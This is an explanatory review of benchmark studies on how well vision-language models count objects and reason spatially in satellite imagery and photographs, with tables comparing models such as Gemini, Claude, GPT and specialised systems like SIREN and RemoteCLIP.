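In early 2024, GPT-4V could describe aerial images but not count reliably in them. *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) compared its counts with the true numbers using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement. R² was 0.68 for buildings and 0.61 for cars, but only 0.20 for trees and 0.08 for animals. It was 0.10 for buildings destroyed in disasters, which the model had to identify by comparing images from before and after.

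*GEOBench-VLM* (2024) broadened such testing to 31 tasks, including counting, locating objects and detecting change. The best of 13 models answered about 41.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing, according to MBZUAI's *Satellites are speaking a visual language that today's AI doesn't quite get* (2025). In counting questions, the wrong options differed from the true count by 20% or 40%, so a rough estimate was often not enough. Accuracy fell as scenes became more crowded.

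Training on satellite images did not reliably help. In *A Vision Centric Remote Sensing Benchmark*, Adejumo, Yeganli and colleagues (2025) applied the MMVP method to overhead images. GPT-4o scored 45.3% and LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 22%. Of two LLaVA versions trained on satellite images, RS-LLaVA scored 26% and GeoChat only 16%, even though the test images came from GeoChat's training data.

Stronger models were still behind specialised systems in November 2026. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, tested them on pairs of images from 15 disasters. The figures are average counting errors per pair:

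| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering zero | 9.31 | 3.27 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.97 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.74 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| RemoteCLIP, fine-tuned | 3.36 | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| SIREN | 2.90 | 1.13 | 0.39 |

The comparison gives RemoteCLIP an advantage, because Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it separately for each question, while the chatbots received only written definitions. Even so, Claude did better than RemoteCLIP on blocked roads. SIREN, the researchers' own system, finds each building or road, classifies it and then counts in ordinary code. It also beat a version of its own pretrained encoder that the researchers had fine-tuned to predict the totals directly (3.15 for damaged buildings), but SIREN needs labels for individual buildings and roads.

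### Counting and spatial tests in late 2026

Exact counting now depends heavily on the model and the picture. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models, though not the largest ones, and counted only exactly right answers. These are five of the results:

| Model | Up to 60 drawn shapes | Photographs, 2 to 10 objects | Photographs, 8 to 80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
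| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0% | 88.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 74.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.0% | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.0% | 58.9% | 14.0% |

Both Gemini models stayed at or above 80% up to about 150 dots, so a generative model can count far beyond ten when the objects are clear. Each column is based on only 50 to 100 images, which makes small differences unreliable.

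Jia and colleagues also let the models mark objects with numbered tags and look at the tagged image. On photographs with up to ten objects, this clearly helped only Qwen3-VL-32B, whose score rose to 78.9%. When the models failed on crowded pictures, it was mostly because they left objects untagged.

Spatial scores also depend on the test. In *Sophon* (2026), which uses generated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%. Open models with 7 billion parameters scored near chance, although they had scored 85% to 94% on older tests such as What's Up. Good results on those tests' simple photographs do not guarantee broader spatial ability.

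Newer models still have difficulty combining several views. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether models can identify which of four images contradicts the others, for example because something in it has moved or is mirrored. GPT-6 Astra Pro chose correctly 39.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people and 25% for guessing. Across the six models tested, 29.5% of the correct choices came with explanations that did not adequately support them.
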